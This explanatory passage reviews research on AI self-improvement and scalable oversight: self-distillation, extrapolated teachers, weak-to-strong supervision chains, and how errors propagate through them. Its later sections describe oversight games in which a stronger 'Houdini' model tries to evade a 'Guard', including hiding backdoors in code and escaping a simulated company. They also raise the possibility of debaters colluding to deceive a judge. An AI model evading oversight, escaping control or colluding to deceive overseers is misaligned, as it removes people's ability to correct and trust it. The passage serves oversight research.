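Two methods from September 2026 update the supervisor continually without collapsing, but both use information from outside the loop. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers call a method self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision, even when it uses outside teachers or verifiers.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, start from on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that is given a verified solution. They noticed that the frozen teacher was poor at prompting the student to reconsider, since at the end of a wrong solution it assigned an average probability of 94.5% to stopping. They therefore replaced the teacher with the latest version of the student after every update, and placed the verified solution in the prompt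 as if the model had written it. An optional step also trains the student on shorter versions of its own solutions that still reach the right answer.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics competitions. Apart from the last column, the models answered with thinking mode off.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | Frozen teacher | Refreshed teacher | Refreshed teacher, plus short rewrites | Untrained, thinking mode on |
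|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.2 | – | 23.3 | 26.9 | 36.9 |
| 4 billion | 17.6 | 25.3 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 60.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.5 | 48.0 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 62.1 |

Refreshing the teacher clearly helped, since the runs with frozen teachers in the table were otherwise the same. But most of the gain came from bringing out an ability the models already had. Switching on thinking mode, with no training, raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 19.5% to 62.1%. Its average answer grew from about 3,900 tokens to 18,100 in thinking mode, and to 19,000 after training with a refreshed teacher. The best trained model beat thinking mode by 3.9 points, and the smallest trained model fell 10 points short of it. The four competitions have only 120 problems in total, and the 8-billion-parameter figures come from the checkpoints that scored best on those problems.

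A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters improved less, from 56.2% to 63.6%, but the length of its answers barely changed, so longer reasoning cannot account for the gain.

Outside information doesn't guarantee stability. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model only on its own short rewrites, without the refreshed teacher, accuracy fell to 2.4%, even though every rewrite had passed an answer check. The check confirmed that the rewrites were correct, but it gave the model no information about when it still needed to reason at length.

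Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, construct a teacher from the direction in which the student is already moving. In each round, reinforcement learning with a verifier changes the model's weights from θ_old to θ_new. The teacher goes a little further in the same direction:

θ_teacher = θ_old + β(θ_new − θ_old)

With β = 1.2, the teacher is 20% further along than the student. The student then learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on the attempts it has already written, and the next round begins. One version uses a moving average of earlier weights as θ_old, and another extrapolates the probabilities instead of the weights. The method resembles the reward extrapolation that Yang, Liu and their colleagues used with a fixed teacher, except that here the teacher changes whenever the student does.

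The better version of RISE had higher average scores on six mathematics tests than reinforcement learning alone: 62.7% versus 60.0% for Qwen3-8B, 50.2% versus 45.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, and 56.4% versus 47.6% for OLMo3-7B. On programming, it learned faster but finished at about the same level.

The researchers also removed each part in turn, which showed that the verifier supplied the direction and distillation turned it into a useful update. Without the verifier, the model extrapolated its own previous moves. Its accuracy on one mathematics test fell to 2.4% within 60 steps, and its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Keeping the verifier but adopting the extrapolated weights directly, without distillation, gave almost no gain over ordinary reinforcement learning.

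Even a good direction stops helping if the weights move too far along it. After 50 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, doubling the total change in a small model's weights raised its score on one competition by 7.3 points. After 100 steps, doubling the change lowered the score by 15 points. RISE therefore lowers β towards 1 as training proceeds. Li and colleagues accept that their method adds no information about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts, so it can make better use of those verdicts but can't correct a wrong one.

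### Passing supervision up a chain

In a chain, each newly trained student becomes the supervisor for the next. Burns and colleagues tried this method, which they call bootstrapping, as an alternative to having a GPT-2-level model supervise GPT-4 directly. The small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to GPT-4.

It was Burns and colleagues' best method for chess puzzles, but the confidence loss did better on the language benchmarks, and extra training on the text of the conversations worked best for reward modelling. They stress that none of their methods worked consistently in all settings.

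The single-step results suggest why chess was different. On chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the size gap between the two models grew, so several small jumps should do better than one large one. On the language benchmarks, PGR rose with the size of the student, so a large jump did little harm.

Suppose a supervisor is right 60% of the time, and three students of increasing size would reach 70%, 80% and 90% if they trained on true labels. Let the PGR be 0.5 at every step. If the supervisor trains the largest student directly, that student closes half of the 30-point gap and reaches 75%. The chain does better:

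| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Accuracy with true labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 72.5% |
| Large | 72.5% | 90% | 81.25% |

The chain does better because its last student has a supervisor that is 72.5% accurate instead of 60%. Each link halves the influence of the original supervisor's accuracy, so it makes up only an eighth of the final result.

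That is also a reason for suspicion. If the original supervisor tossed a coin on yes-or-no questions, the same arithmetic would give the three students 60%, 70% and 80%, even though the labels contained no information. With enough small links, the final student would approach 90% whatever the first supervisor knew. PGR therefore cannot stay constant in every case, and anyone relying on a chain needs evidence that it does for the models and task in question.

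The comparison changes if PGR depends on the size of the jump. If a single jump still achieves a PGR of 0.5, a chain with the same PGR at every link does better only if that PGR is above about 0.31. With PGRs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chain ends at 73.6%, just below the single jump. If the single jump reaches a PGR of 0.8, as it nearly did with the confidence loss on the language benchmarks, the large student gets 84% without a chain. The chain does better for chess. With a PGR near zero for the single jump and 0.4 for each link, roughly as in the single-step experiments, the single jump would end at about 60% and the chain at about 78%.

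### Errors that pass through every link

PGR measures how many errors disappear, not which ones. Suppose the original supervisor gets 40 out of every 100 questions wrong, five of them because it always treats negative numbers as positive. The labels contain no counterexamples, so the first student can learn this as a rule and give the next student the same five wrong labels, and so on. By the end of the chain, accuracy has risen to 81.25%, but the five errors remain. They made up an eighth of the original supervisor's errors and are now more than a quarter of the final student's.

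A student drops such an error only if something keeps it from learning the rule or favors a different answer. The student might be unable to represent the rule, training might stop before it learns the rule, or pretraining might already have taught it the correct answer. These conditions are less likely in a chain of similar models. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, smaller students copied more of their supervisors' mistakes than larger ones did, so replacing one large jump between supervisor and student with several small ones may pass on more errors at each link, even as it improves the labels overall.

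Shared errors are just as much of a problem when the supervisor only checks the student's answers. Suppose the student is wrong on 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the supervisor on 30%. If their errors are unrelated, the supervisor can catch 70% of the student's mistakes, and the two models agree on 66% of the questions. If the supervisor also makes every one of the student's mistakes, it catches none of them, and the models agree on 80%. Someone without the true answers might well find the higher agreement more reassuring.

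*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* names this danger in its title. Its weak-to-strong experiments also showed a benefit from differences between supervisor and student. Some knowledge passed from the supervisor to the student, which can happen only where their errors differ.

Using different judging methods can also supply some of the missing variety, even within one model. Song and colleagues found that a model's scores depended a good deal on the scoring method. Accepting only answers that passed three methods gave the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model a gap of 3.7 points on mathematics, compared with 2.5 for the best single method. But a mistake caused by information the model lacks could pass all three.

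### When every link has to hold

Accuracy is the wrong measure if a single failure can ruin the whole chain. If an untrustworthy model got past its supervisor and then supervised the next model, its average accuracy on ordinary questions would not matter much. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study such chains, which they call nested scalable oversight. They treat each link as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a stronger Houdini, which tries to evade it.

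They rate the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Houdini's score in the game is E_H and the Guard's is E_G, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. The researchers had language models play four games against each other and measured how a model's score in each role rose with its general ability. They then calculated the chance that a chain of Guards would oversee a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, with the best number of links for each game.

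| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the highest, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In all four games, the chances fall further as the Houdini gets stronger.

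More links don't always help, because every link has to succeed and their chances multiply. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched in the game, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to the score in either role. A single link across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9.1% of the time. If two links of 200 points replace it, each succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 5.8% of the time.

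Now suppose the game gives the Guard a 500-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. Against a Houdini 500 points more able, a single link succeeds half the time. Dividing the distance among three links raises the Guard's chance of winning each game to 87%, and the whole chain succeeds 66% of the time. With four links, the chain succeeds 65% of the time. Dividing the distance helps only if the Guard has an advantage at equal ability, and even then too many links lower the overall chance.

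Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from single games and never ran a chain of several links. They assume that the links are independent and that a Houdini, once overseen successfully, becomes a fully reliable Guard. The second assumption leaves out the kind of error that passed through the accuracy chain, where each student was an improvement but still carried a flaw. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and they acted as adversaries only because a prompt told them to. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the rule for when extra links help does not depend on them.

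The same rule applies if oversight has to succeed with every new generation of models. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding each time, it has only a 48% chance of succeeding for seven generations in a row.

### Debate as a better supervisor

Debate might improve each link in the chain. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge hears objections it might not have thought of before deciding between them. In experiments by Engels and colleagues, the debaters argued for three rounds, and the judge could not see the source text for reading questions. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters, so general ability helped the overseer more than the models it oversaw. On the fourth set, ability made little difference in either role.

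Research that Engels and colleagues cite has found that interacting with a stronger debater can make a judge more accurate. More accurate verdicts should make better training labels. But these experiments measured the verdicts without training a student on them, so they don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a student. Debate also has systematic weaknesses. Some false positions may be easier to argue for, and two capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

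### Is a chain better than one supervisor?

The argument for bootstrapped oversight is that a more capable model can be a better supervisor. Song and colleagues found larger gaps with stronger judges, and in some of Engels and colleagues' games, Guards gain more from ability than Houdinis do. The chess experiment showed that intermediate models can pass supervision to a student that learns little from the original supervisor. For tasks beyond human ability, the last model in the chain may also be the best supervisor available.

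The evidence that a chain of supervisors improves accuracy comes mainly from chess puzzles, where every answer can be checked afterwards. The labels passed between models contain no new information about the task, so any further improvement has to come from the next student's pretraining. That may be enough to correct scattered mistakes, but it is much less likely to correct an error that all the models share. A chain also makes a shared error harder to notice, because each new supervisor's labels repeat it.

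Checking each link would help with both problems. True answers to a sample of questions would show whether PGR was falling, and questions resembling known mistakes could reveal an error before it was passed on. Both checks are easiest at the bottom of the chain, where people can still do the task, and become harder as the models move further beyond their original supervisor.
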